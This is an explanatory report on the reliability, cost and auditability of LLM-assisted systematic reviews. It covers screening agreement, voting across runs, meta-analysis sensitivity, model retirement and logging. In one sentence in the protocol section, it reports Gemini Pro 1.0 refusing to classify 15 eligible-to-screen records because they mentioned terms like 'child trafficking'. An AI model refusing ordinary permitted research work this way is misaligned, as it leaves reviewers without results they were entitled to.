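Hanegraaf and colleagues suggest using human agreement as a minimum standard for machine-assisted reviews. This works only if the human and machine figures measure the same kind of agreement. Two runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with a kappa of 0.83, just above the human average of 0.82 for abstracts, yet they missed 40 of the same eligible papers.

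The opposing view is that human disagreement is less dangerous because double review reveals it. The protocol *Video‐based interventions for promoting positive social behaviour in children with autism* cites Cochrane's rule that two people must screen studies and extract outcome data. When they disagree, they have to discuss the record or ask someone else. A single AI run gives the team no disagreements to discuss.

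Adding a second model doesn't necessarily restore this safeguard. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review that used two models for screening, states that "two LLMs are not two independent human screeners". In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 disagreed more than the human screeners did, but their disagreements caught a smaller share of the missed papers.

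Double review also has limits, because two reviewers can agree with each other and still differ from another pair. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two outside reviewers rated 109 physical therapy trials and resolved their disagreements. Their overall risk-of-bias ratings matched Cochrane's barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02. The low agreement that Nyrhi and colleagues found between models and published ratings therefore doesn't by itself show that the models were worse than a second human team.

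Training can make human reviewers more consistent. *Effect of standardized training* compared minimal with intensive training for four people new to risk-of-bias rating, who assessed 56 trials. Their agreement with experienced raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 across the items after minimal training and from 0.41 to 0.90 after intensive training. A fair comparison between people and a model would therefore give both equally clear rules.

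Much of this dispute depends on which human task the model replaces. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) envisions a workflow in which a person screens every record, the model is the second screener, and a person resolves disagreements. In the gaze review, pairing the lead with GPT-5.4 worked almost as well as pairing the lead with the assistants. This arrangement saves the second screener's time but not the first's. If a single model run replaces both people, the team loses the comparison that would have exposed most of the missed papers.

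### How one lost trial can change the result

Suppose four trials test whether a drug prevents heart attacks, and each reports an odds ratio. A ratio below 1 means the odds of a heart attack were lower with the drug, and a ratio of 1 means there was no difference. Researchers pool the logarithms of the ratios so that halving and doubling the odds count as equal changes in opposite directions.

The weights (one divided by the squared standard error) work as in the melatonin example, which used the same fixed-effect method.

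| Trial | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 25 | 30.5% |
| 2 | 0.78 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 16 | 19.5% |
| 3 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 25 | 30.5% |
| 4 | 1.05 | +0.05 | 0.25 | 16 | 19.5% |

The pooled log odds ratio is:

(25 × −0.40 + 16 × −0.25 + 25 × −0.10 + 16 × 0.05) / 82 = −0.191

The standard error of the log odds ratio is 1 / √82 = 0.110, so its 95% interval runs from −0.408 to 0.025. Converting back from logarithms gives an odds ratio of 0.83, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.03. This interval includes 1, so the result is not statistically significant.

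If the screening tool misses the fourth trial, the remaining weights add up to 66 and the pooled log odds ratio becomes −16.5 / 66 = −0.25. The odds ratio is now 0.78, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.99, and the result is significant. Losing any other single trial would not have that effect:

| Trial lost | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.67–1.03 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70–1.17 |
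| 2 | 0.84 | 0.66–1.07 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.61–1.03 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.61–0.99 |

Losing trial 1 moves the estimate further than losing trial 4 does, but leaves the result non-significant. Significance alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a missing trial matters. The estimated reduction in the odds of a heart attack is 17% with all four trials and 22% without trial 4, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Reporting "no significant effect" in the first case and "the drug prevents heart attacks" in the second greatly exaggerates how much the evidence changed.

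If a tool had an independent 95% chance of keeping each trial, it would keep all four in 81% of runs. In about 4% of runs, it would lose only the fourth trial and produce a significant result.

### When a lost record matters little

Many lost records never affect the pooled result. The paper may be ineligible, report no data on the outcome, or be a second report of a trial already in the review. Of the 94 records on which the two GPT-5.4 runs disagreed, only 29 were known to be eligible.

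When an eligible trial is lost, the change depends on its share of the weight, s, and on how far its result is from the pooled one:

change in pooled result = s / (1 − s) × (pooled result − trial's result)

Trial 2 had as much weight as trial 4, but its result was much closer to the pooled result, so losing it barely changed the estimate. A small trial can have an extreme result and still have little effect on the estimate. Suppose a fifth trial had an odds ratio of 1.82 and a standard error of 0.80 on the log scale. It would have less than 2% of the weight, and losing it would change the pooled odds ratio only from 0.84 to 0.83.

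A conclusion is also safer when the interval is far from 1. If every log odds ratio in the original example were 0.30 lower, the pooled odds ratio would be 0.61 (interval 0.49 to 0.76) with all four trials and 0.58 (0.45 to 0.73) without the fourth. Both intervals would be entirely below 1, so leaving out the fourth trial would not change the conclusion.

Missing trials is more serious if leaving them out favours one result. For example, authors may be less likely to mention an outcome in the abstract when the treatment made no difference to it. A tool that screens abstracts could then miss those trials on every run, which would bias the pooled result in the same direction.

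### What repeated reviews did to pooled results

Hamilton and colleagues also redid the first meta-analysis in each of their ten reviews. They called a result fully replicable if neither the estimate nor the width of its confidence interval changed by more than 10%. They called a change meaningful if the result reversed direction or gained or lost statistical significance.

| | First attempt | After the team investigated the differences |
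|---|---|---|
| Not fully replicable | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Meaningfully different | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In the first attempt, the two reviewers didn't know the original results, and the only meaningful difference came from one misclassified study. The team then compared its work with the original reviews and corrected its own mistakes. The remaining differences came mainly from unclear eligibility criteria, missing rules for choosing between results, and extraction errors in the original reviews.

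The 10% test is strict for small meta-analyses like these, which originally pooled between two and eight studies. In the heart-attack example, losing any one of the four trials would widen the interval by more than 10% and so fail the test, but only the loss of trial 4 would count as meaningful.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that inconsistencies seldom changed the pooled results in a meaningful way. But their test could not show the full effect of inconsistent searches, because the reviewers worked from papers the original teams had found. A trial missing from the original search could not enter the new meta-analysis. The team also checked only ten reviews, so even though it found no meaningful differences, the true rate could be as high as 28%. When the team tried other reasonable ways of handling uncertain data in two of the meta-analyses, one result lost significance and the other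 reversed direction.

An earlier replication by Ford and colleagues, which Hamilton and colleagues summarise, found larger effects. It covered 16 meta-analyses from eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had missed a total of 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35 others, and there were 80 extraction errors. Correcting these errors changed five of the 16 pooled estimates by at least 10% and reversed the statistical significance of four. In the 201 reviews of side effects, by contrast, extraction errors were common but meaningfully changed fewer than 10% of the meta-analyses.

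These figures describe human errors and don't apply directly to AI tools, which may miss different trials or misread different numbers. The gaze review had nothing to pool and the Elicit extraction test left out effect sizes, so neither could show how variation between AI runs affects a pooled result. A team can measure this effect in its own review by repeating the same meta-analysis with each run's included trials and extracted data, then comparing the estimates and intervals.

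## Can repeated runs make the results dependable?

A team that runs its tool several times has to combine the results into one. It can keep a paper if any run keeps it, take a majority vote, or accept only unanimous decisions and send the rest to a person. All three rules depend on the runs making different mistakes.

### Three rules and their arithmetic

Suppose a model keeps a record with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. At least one of five runs keeps it with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A majority keeps it with this probability:

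p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The three terms cover five, four and three votes to keep the record.

| One run keeps it | Any of five keeps it | Majority of five keeps it | The five runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 23% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 84% | 83% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% | 83% |
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% | 23% |

Taking a majority vote across repeated runs reinforces whatever decision the model already tends to make. An eligible paper with a 70% chance of being included on one run has an 84% chance in a vote of five independent runs, but one with a 30% chance drops to 16%. Voting makes the decision more consistent in both cases, though in the second it also makes the model more likely to wrongly exclude the paper.

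The next table applies the rules to 1,000 records, of which 100 are eligible and 900 are ineligible. The model has a 70% chance of keeping each eligible record and a 5% chance of keeping each ineligible one.

| Rule | Eligible papers missed | Ineligible papers to read in full | Abstracts for a person to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| Any of five | under 1 | 204 | 0 |
| Majority of five | 16 | 1 | 0 |
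| Unanimous, rest referred | under 1, plus the person's misses | almost none, plus the person's errors | 287 |

If reviewers keep every paper that any run selects, they lose almost no eligible papers but have more than four times as many ineligible papers to read. This rule can also make the list less repeatable. Two single runs would differ on 9.5% of the ineligible records, while two sets of five runs combined this way would differ on 35%.

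Under both the unanimity rule and the any-run rule, the model alone excludes a paper only when all five runs reject it. The unanimity rule also has a person judge the disputed abstracts before anyone reads the full papers. This saves reading but adds another chance of error, since people screening abstracts alone also miss some relevant studies. Extra runs send more abstracts to that person because they reveal more disagreements.

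These gains disappear if the model always keeps the same 70 of 100 eligible papers and rejects the other 30. A single run still finds 70%, but every rule misses the same 30 papers unless a person checks the papers that all runs reject.

### What combining runs achieved

The two GPT-5.4 runs in the gaze review were closer to that second case. They found 261 and 262 of the 316 known eligible papers. Figalová and colleagues calculate that keeping every record that either run kept would have found 276. The repeat would have added 15 eligible papers and required reading 55 more records in full, which is a good use of reading time, but both runs missed the remaining 40 eligible papers.

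If every eligible paper had the same 83% chance of being kept on each run, both runs would have missed only about nine papers, rather than 40. The counts fit a simple pattern in which GPT-5.4 has a 94% chance of keeping each of about 277 papers on any run and never keeps the other 39. Under that pattern, a third run would add about one paper. The real pattern is probably less tidy, and later runs might find a few more, but there is little reason to expect five or ten runs to recover most of the 40.

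Majority voting did little for the risk-of-bias ratings in the PFAS study. GPT-5 mini's ratings still matched the human consensus in about 64% of cases, and Gemini 3's improved slightly, from 51% to 54%. In 143 of GPT-5 mini's 1,019 cases, at least one run gave the reviewers' rating but was outvoted, and in another 224 no run gave it. Voting doesn't cancel out errors that mostly go in the same direction, and Adam and colleagues found that the model's first rating was stricter than the reviewers' in 33% of cases and more lenient in only 3%.

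Voting should work better against occasional failures. MiniMax's data extraction scores varied widely across three runs, possibly because one run went badly wrong. If so, voting would have overridden that run wherever the other two agreed. The any-run rule doesn't suit extraction because each table cell needs a single value, so the options are to use the most common answer or refer the cell for review.

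### Is a different model a better second opinion?

People and models screened the same records in the gaze review, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows what each second screening would have added to the first GPT-5.4 run if the team had kept every record that either one kept.

| Second opinion | Eligible papers added | Records added | Records per eligible paper added |
|---|---|---|---|
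| GPT-5.4 again | 15 | 55 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 34 | 327 | 9.6 |
| Student assistants | 35 | 155 | 4.4 |
| Review lead | 46 | 155 | 3.4 |

Gemini 3 recovered more than twice as many missed papers as the repeat run, but it required far more irrelevant reading. The assistants recovered about as many as Gemini 3 with less than half the extra records. The repeat run's figure may be slightly too low because nobody read the papers that only it had kept.

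In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of models on 119,695 records from 23 Cochrane reviews. A "parallel" pair kept a record if either model voted to keep it, while a "series" pair kept it only if both did. The counts below are calculated from their reported rates.

| Screener | Eligible papers found, of 271 | Records kept, approximately |
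|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 245 | 6,400 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 223 | 2,300 |
| Either (parallel) | 254 | 6,800 |
| Both (series) | 214 | 1,900 |

Both models missed the same 17 papers. If their errors had been independent, the models would have had only about five missed papers in common. Huotala and colleagues also found that different models mostly make the same screening decisions, with an average agreement (AC1) of 0.83, although easy rejections account for part of that agreement.

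Four of the parallel pairs found every eligible paper, but all four included GPT-3.5 with a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 found every eligible paper by itself but kept about 58% of all records, so the second model could not find any more eligible papers.

Running one model repeatedly can add even less. When Sanghera and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro three times on a smaller set of 800 records, the median kappa between runs across the reviews was 1.00, so a vote among such runs would almost always return the first run's answer.

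In more elaborate setups, one model adjudicates between others, or the models debate. *Large language model based multiagent collaboration for abstract* (2026) found that a simple majority vote across models performed very well and cost less than adjudication.

### Three models that must agree

Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accepted a decision only when GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini Pro 1.0 all agreed. In their own review of 2,514 records, three people first screened 471, which exposed unclear criteria and gave the team a reference set. The team then tried 22 versions of the prompt.

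The models agreed on 402 of those 471 records and made five errors, including one wrongly rejected relevant record. That result could have been too optimistic because the team had tuned the prompt on the same records, but it held up on the rest of the review. The models agreed on another 1,647 records. When one reviewer later screened these, the reviewer's decisions differed from the models' on 41, and the models had wrongly rejected only one more relevant record.

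People had to settle the remaining 396 records. Hilkenmeier and colleagues calculate that the method cut human decisions by 71%, from 5,028 to 1,458. They count two decisions for each of the 471 reference records, although three people screened them. Counting all three gives 1,929 decisions, a 62% reduction.

They also applied the rule to four older datasets. Across all six, the models agreed on 57% to 85% of records, and the agreed decisions were more accurate than a majority vote on all the records. The whole gain comes from leaving the harder records to people, because a majority vote gives the same answer when the models are unanimous.

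Unanimous decisions were less reliable in some of the older datasets. Of the relevant records on which the models agreed, they rejected 12% in one dataset and 15% in another. Hilkenmeier and colleagues propose a stopping rule that returns a team to manual screening if results on the reference set are poor, with example thresholds of 0.8 for Krippendorff's alpha and 0.9 for the F1 score. Both datasets would have passed, so a team worried about missed studies needs a separate threshold for recall.

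### Does disagreement predict error?

In Hilkenmeier's reference set, a majority vote was much more likely to be wrong when different models disagreed. The reported scores imply that the vote made about 22 errors on the 471 records. Five were among the 402 unanimous decisions, which leaves about 17 among the 69 disputed ones. The error rate was therefore about 1% when the models agreed and 25% when they didn't. *Beyond human gold standards*, which tested several models on classifying abstracts and extracting information, likewise found that checking for agreement among them filtered out errors and could flag uncertain cases for people.

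Evidence on repeated runs of one model is mixed. *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated* tested how consistently models label files in biomedical repositories. Two runs of GPT-5.2 agreed on 95.3% of files when human annotators had been confident and 94.4% when they had been less confident. GPT-5.2 and a smaller GPT model agreed on 90.3% of the first group and 79.7% of the second. Disagreement between models therefore tracked human confidence much better than disagreement between runs did, but human confidence is only a rough proxy for error.

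In the gaze review, the first GPT-5.4 run missed 55 eligible papers. The second run disagreed with it on 8% of records, which included 15 of the missed papers (27%). GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 disagreed on 38% of records, which included 34 of the missed papers (62%). Checking the disagreements between repeated runs would therefore find more misses per record checked than checking those between models, but it would leave most misses undetected. Similarly, comparing two Elicit runs revealed fewer than a quarter of the extraction errors.

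A model's own expressions of doubt may be less useful. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to screen records from eight drug reviews. When the model reported low or medium confidence, or used words such as "unclear", they showed it a separate classifier's output and asked it to reconsider. They did this for 22% of records, and the model never changed its decision.

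Rahgozar and Mortezaagha conclude that current models cannot identify which of their own decisions need another look, but a test of one model on one set of reviews is weak support for that. The complete absence of changes also needs checking, because their software saved replies by record, test condition, classifier label and model. If the first and second requests shared all four, it would have returned the first reply again. Showing the model the classifier's output only when the classifier was unsure gave the highest average recall of the five methods they tested, 92%, for 5% more text processed.

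### What the extra runs cost

Hilkenmeier and colleagues paid about $100 for three models to screen 2,043 records, or about 5 cents a record and 1.6 cents a decision. In the gaze review, the lead took 62 seconds per record and the assistants took 86, while Huotala and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 89. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, one human decision costs between 52 and 74 cents, while five model decisions cost about 8 cents.

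The main burden is therefore the time people spend settling disagreements. In the EasySLR test, five consecutive runs disagreed on about 149 of 1,523 records. At 62 to 89 seconds each, one person could settle them in roughly three to four hours, whereas screening every record would take 26 to 38 hours. Runs through a chat website also require hands-on work, which Figalová and colleagues estimate at 12 to 24 minutes for each GPT-5.4 run with files of about 100 records.

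The cost of quality ratings is less certain. Adam and colleagues estimate 1.1 cents per paper with Gemini 3 Flash and 25 cents with GPT-5 mini. Five runs would cost about 6 cents per paper with Gemini 3 Flash and $1.25 with GPT-5 mini. The GPT-5 mini estimate implies a price of about $16 per million tokens, which seems high for a small model.

### A procedure that a team can defend

Hida and colleagues recommend automating a decision only when all repeated runs agree on it. They would have a person decide the rest and check a sample of the unanimous decisions, but they did not test this rule on their two reviews. The sample check is essential because runs can agree and still be wrong, as they would if a model rejected every record.

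They suggest starting with a pilot on 50 to 100 papers. That was reasonable for their reviews, in which more than 30% of papers were eligible. If only 5% are eligible, a pilot of 100 papers contains about five eligible ones, and a model that keeps all five could still have a true recall as low as 55%. To rule out a recall below 90% with 95% confidence, the pilot needs at least 29 eligible papers, and the model has to keep every one.

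The team should run the pilot more than once and check which papers each run misses. If the runs miss different papers, combining their results can recover some of them. If every run misses the same papers, the team needs a better prompt, another model or a person.

Before the main screening, the team should write the number of runs and the rule for combining them into its protocol, so that it can't keep adding runs until it likes the list. The protocol also has to cover how failed answers are counted. Gemini Pro 1.0 refused to classify 15 of Hilkenmeier's records because they contained terms such as "child trafficking". Sanghera and colleagues counted repeated failures as "include", which is the safer choice. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha's software treated badly formatted replies as "exclude", so a formatting error could remove an eligible paper.

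The person who settles disagreements should not see the models' decisions. Hilkenmeier's team removed them from the file before giving it to the reviewer.

For screening, the audit should concentrate on unanimous rejections, since someone will read the unanimous inclusions in full anyway. *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, a published review, used Claude for a first pass. The reviewers rechecked a random 66 of the 663 records that Claude had proposed to exclude and agreed with every exclusion. Even so, at the usual 95% confidence level, up to 27 of the 663 exclusions could have been wrong, which is more than the 24 records Claude had put forward for a closer look.

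A 10% audit is better at catching frequent errors. Both GPT-5.4 runs in the gaze review rejected 583 records, including the 40 missed papers. A random sample of 58 of those records would have contained about four of the missed papers on average, with a 99% chance of at least one.

The protocol should state what reviewers will do if the audit finds a missed paper, such as screening all the rejected records by hand. Restoring only the papers found in a 10% sample would leave out about 90% of the missed papers.

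## How can a review be audited when its model can no longer be rerun?

A team can repeat a run only while it has access to the model. The EasySLR screening test, published in November 2026, used GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI will shut down on 11 December. After that, anyone checking the test will have to work from whatever the researchers saved.

### How a model changes or disappears

Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could identify the primes in the same set of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% because the June version answered "not prime" almost every time, while GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

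The prompt told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, but by June its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the drop came from the June version not following it. A screening prompt that tells a model to check each criterion before answering could fail in the same way after an update.

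Ordinary variation between runs is too small to explain such changes. On a second maths task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues repeated questions to the same version, its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. The same paper describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

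Some model names are designed to refer to newer models over time. Google Cloud calls a name that always points to the latest stable model an "auto-updated alias". In Google's developer interface, the name "gemini-flash-latest" switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A methods section that gives only this name doesn't identify which model the review used.

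Providers also withdraw models altogether. The table uses release dates, or the dates in the models' full names.

| Model | From | Until | Weeks | What happens to a later request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | It fails |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 70 | It fails |
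| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 91 | It fails |

A typical systematic review takes more than 67 weeks, so a team could have started with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lost access to it before finishing. When Google redirects requests from one model to another, the change is harder to notice than a failed request because an old script still runs and returns plausible decisions.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants such as deep research models, but may give only two weeks for previews. It announced the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. Google gave 15 days' notice for one version of its deep research agent. Shutdown dates can also differ between platforms, since Amazon's cloud service sets its own schedule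 for Claude models.

A rerun can fail even if the model is still available. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's interface rejects any request that includes a temperature, so an old script that sets it to zero no longer works with that version. When Google replaced its Antigravity agent in September 2026, the new version had file-search tools that the old one lacked. In ChatGPT, OpenAI moves saved conversations from retired models to newer ones, so reopening one doesn't bring back the old model. Elicit changed its extraction algorithm in the middle of the study by Lagisz and colleagues.

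Access can also differ between users. Since September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. A review team may therefore be able to rerun its own work when an outside auditor can't.

### What happened when researchers reran published studies

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of the 18 could be run. Angermeir and colleagues repeated each one up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. They fully reproduced none, partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three.

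One of the failures was a study of translating computer code. The original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but none of 15 new runs got above 56%, a gap too large to be random variation. The paper named the model only as "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a version themselves. They also had to build the software environment that tested the translations. Differences in either could have contributed to the gap.

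A "partly reproduced" result can also be weak evidence. In a study of finding security flaws, precision under one prompt ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 runs. The published figure of 75.2% fell within that range, but the range is so wide that many other figures would have too.

Retired models affected five of the 18 studies that had looked complete. Missing files affected six, and unspecified or conflicting software versions also affected six. Ten of the 18 didn't give the exact model version in their code, and eight of the 85 articles didn't name a model at all. Most of these problems were within the authors' control.

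OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a fixed version's outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues couldn't test this because they found too few studies that had specified a fixed version. A study now under way may help show whether a fixed version stays the same over time. Its protocol, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), calls for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract 1,100 values from the same 25 trials at the start, after a week and after a month. It doesn't include a same-day repeat, however, so a difference after one week could be ordinary variation between runs.

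### Reviews that stay open for years

Some teams update a review whenever new trials appear. After a few years, one model will have screened the older records and another the newer ones. If the second model is stricter, the review may find fewer relevant trials over time even though researchers are publishing just as many.

The team can measure the effect of changing models during the notice period, while both models are available. Suppose two runs of the old model disagree on 20 of the 900 melatonin records, while the old and new models disagree on 60. About 40 of the 60 disagreements probably come from the change of model, and a person can check all 60. At the 1.6 cents per decision that Hilkenmeier's team paid, screening 900 records with the new model would cost about $14.

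The known eligible trials provide a second test, but a weak one in a small review. If the new model keeps all three melatonin trials, its true recall could still be as low as 37%, so people need to check a sample of what it rejects in each update.

The old decisions should stay in the file, each labelled with the model that made it. If the team overwrites them with the new model's decisions, nobody can reconstruct the earlier edition of the review.

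### What a team has to save

For every run, the team should record the exact model identifier, interface, date, settings and full prompt. Any other records needed depend on the stage of the review.

| Stage | Inputs to save | Outputs to save | Human changes to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Question given to the tool, final query for each database | All records found, before and after removing duplicates | Edits to the query |
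| Screening | Criteria, records, batches and their order | Every reply from every run | Settled disagreements, corrected decisions |
| Data extraction | Field definitions, list of the exact files used | Each value with its supporting passage | Old value, new value and reason |
| Risk of bias | Rating guidance, passages supplied | Rating and reason for each domain | Final rating and who chose it |
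| Pooling | Final data table, analysis code, software versions | Estimates and intervals | Studies left out by hand |
| AI-written report | Question, agent version | Queries, pages opened, first draft | Edits to the draft |

Batches and their order matter because when a model screens 100 records in one conversation, earlier records can influence its later decisions. Each record also needs an identifier that never changes. Row numbers are unreliable because sorting the spreadsheet would attach decisions to the wrong papers.

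The review team should save the model's replies exactly as they arrived, along with the code that cleaned them. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha's software recorded badly formatted replies as exclusions, and a reader who had only the cleaned table couldn't tell these from real decisions to exclude. The team should keep failed and discarded runs for the same reason.

Prompts are hard to recover later. *LLM Task Prompts*, a supplement to a 2026 attempt to replicate two medical reviews with Claude Sonnet 5, lists each version of each prompt and the runs that used it. The file originally included a reconstruction of one lost prompt and a statement that its instructions matched the previous version. The real prompt was later found to contain two extra instructions, but one passage in the file still contains the old statement. The author also hadn't logged each session's model and effort setting, and later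 confirmed them from what the interface had displayed.

Teams should keep prompts in their own files even if a provider offers to store them. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its stored-prompt feature to end on 30 November 2026.

The gaze review is a good example of an open archive. Figalová and colleagues put their screening manual and its earlier versions, the 1,131 records, the prompts, the outputs and the analysis script on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public repository. They gave each record a permanent identifier and kept the records in the order their reference manager exported them in. They checked the outputs for missing or duplicate records and edited the LLM's decisions only to standardise their format. Anyone can use these files to recount the 94 decisions that changed between the two GPT-5.4 runs, even if GPT-5.4 is no longer available.

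The team couldn't record the exact model version in the archive because ChatGPT's website displayed only a general model name. In the run with ten records at a time, GPT-5.4 gave its decisions in the conversation and then copied them into a spreadsheet. The team could have checked every copied decision but didn't. If the model miscopied one, anyone working from the spreadsheet will repeat the mistake.

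### One screening decision in full

This invented entry covers one record in the melatonin review. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | R0417, with title, abstract and DOI in records_v1.csv (checksum 7c1e9a) |
| Run | 2 of 3 planned, started by J.M. |
| Date and time | 2 November 2026, 14:05 UTC |
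| Model requested | gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, through OpenAI's developer interface |
| Model named in reply | gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 |
| Settings | Reasoning effort medium, web search off, no temperature or seed sent |
| Prompt | screen_v3.txt (checksum b20f44) |
| Batch | 5 of 9, records R0401 to R0500 in export order, position 17 |
| Failed attempts | One at 14:02, timed out with no reply, log saved |
| Raw reply | "R0417; EXCLUDE; participants rotate between day and night shifts" |
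| Cleaning | clean.py, version 1.2, stored the decision as "exclude" |
| Other runs | Run 1 "include", run 3 "exclude" |
| Rule in protocol | Any disagreement goes to a person who can't see the models' decisions |
| Human decision | "Include", A.K., 4 November 2026 |
| Human reason | The protocol accepts rotating shifts if at least half are at night; the abstract gives 60% |
| Final result | Kept for full-text screening |

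An auditor can follow this record from the search results to the final list without running GPT-5.1. They can also read the abstract to check whether A.K. applied the protocol correctly. If they disagree, they can change that one decision and recompute the review.

The entry can also reveal a problem with the prompt. If screen_v3.txt doesn't mention the rule about half the shifts, the model may have rejected other trials of rotating nurses for the same reason. To find them, the auditor can search all 900 replies for the word "rotate".

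### What the log can't establish

A log of a single run doesn't show whether its decision was typical. If the team had saved only run 2, readers would see a clear exclusion with a sensible reason. The other two runs show that the model's decisions varied, but even three runs give only a rough idea of how often the model would include the trial.

The reason a model gives for excluding a trial may not have caused the exclusion. For example, the model might write "participants rotate between day and night shifts" to fit the requested format but have excluded the trial for another reason. A researcher could test the stated reason by changing "rotating shifts" to "night shifts" in the abstract, submitting it many times and checking whether the exclusions stop. The team has to run this test before the provider retires the model.

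If the team publicly deposits checksums of its files on a certain date, readers can tell whether anyone changed the files afterwards, but not whether the team left out other runs.

### Keeping only the best run

A complete and accurate log of one run can still be misleading if the team chose that run for its result. In the heart-attack example, about 4% of runs lost only the fourth trial, which made the drug's effect significant. A team that ran the tool 20 times would have a 58% chance of getting at least one such run. It could publish that run with every prompt and reply, and an auditor would reconstruct the significant result exactly.

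Rerunning the model and reporting only the preferred list is selective reporting, just like measuring 20 outcomes and publishing only the one that worked. A team can do this unintentionally, because someone may stop rerunning when the list "looks right", and it may look right because it supports what the team expected.

A registered protocol (a dated public plan) makes this easier to detect. It should specify the model, the prompt, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. It should also define a failed run, for example as one that returns fewer than 900 decisions. The definition must not depend on which papers the run kept. An auditor can then compare the planned runs with those in the archive.

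Figalová and colleagues reported all seven LLM runs from their registered study. Before they saw the results, they decided which two would help select papers for full reading. That choice wasn't in the registered plan, so readers have to rely on their account of when they made it. The archive does include a list of changes to the plan. Kudelka also registered the search audit on OSF, and its cap of 20 results per run left less room to pick the better-looking papers.

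Registration can't prevent a team from secretly trying the tool first, but a provider's usage records offer a partial check. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies an account's requests. If a team creates one key for the review and archives the export, an auditor can see whether the total use fits the number of logged runs. The auditor still wouldn't see runs made under another key.

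### Copyright, closed tools and open weights

Teams usually can't publish the full papers that a model read, because journals or authors hold the copyright. They can publish each paper's DOI, a list of the files used, the extracted values and page numbers, and short supporting quotes where the law allows. An auditor with access to the journals can then check the values. Teams need to do the same for supplementary files, since an outcome may appear only there.

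Some tools export only a final table, without the prompts, raw replies or model version. A team can save the table after every run, note the date and take screenshots of the settings, but it can't recover what the tool doesn't export. If the table lists only included papers, nobody can audit the exclusions. In that case the team should have people screen the records too, or use the tool only to find extra papers.

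Developer interfaces make logging easier. Since October 2026, Google has stored requests by default for new paid projects on its main interface, though older projects keep their previous setting. Teams should still save their own copies because they can't control how long the provider's service lasts.

A team that uses an open-weight model can keep the model file, so the model can't be retired. The file for Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, takes up about 470 GB at two bytes per parameter. That fits on an external drive but not in the memory of one GPU, so an auditor would need expensive hardware. The team would also have to save the software. Angermeir and colleagues used containers, which bundle a program with the exact versions of everything it needs.

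Retired hosted models may become available again. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to make past models available to the public again, but it hasn't set a date. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available, and acknowledges that retirements limit research. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few auditors could afford it.

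Angermeir and colleagues suggest comparing commercial models with open ones as a precaution, though they didn't test whether this improves reproducibility. Rerunning the open model would check only that model's decisions, but it would still give later teams a fixed point of comparison when the commercial model changes.

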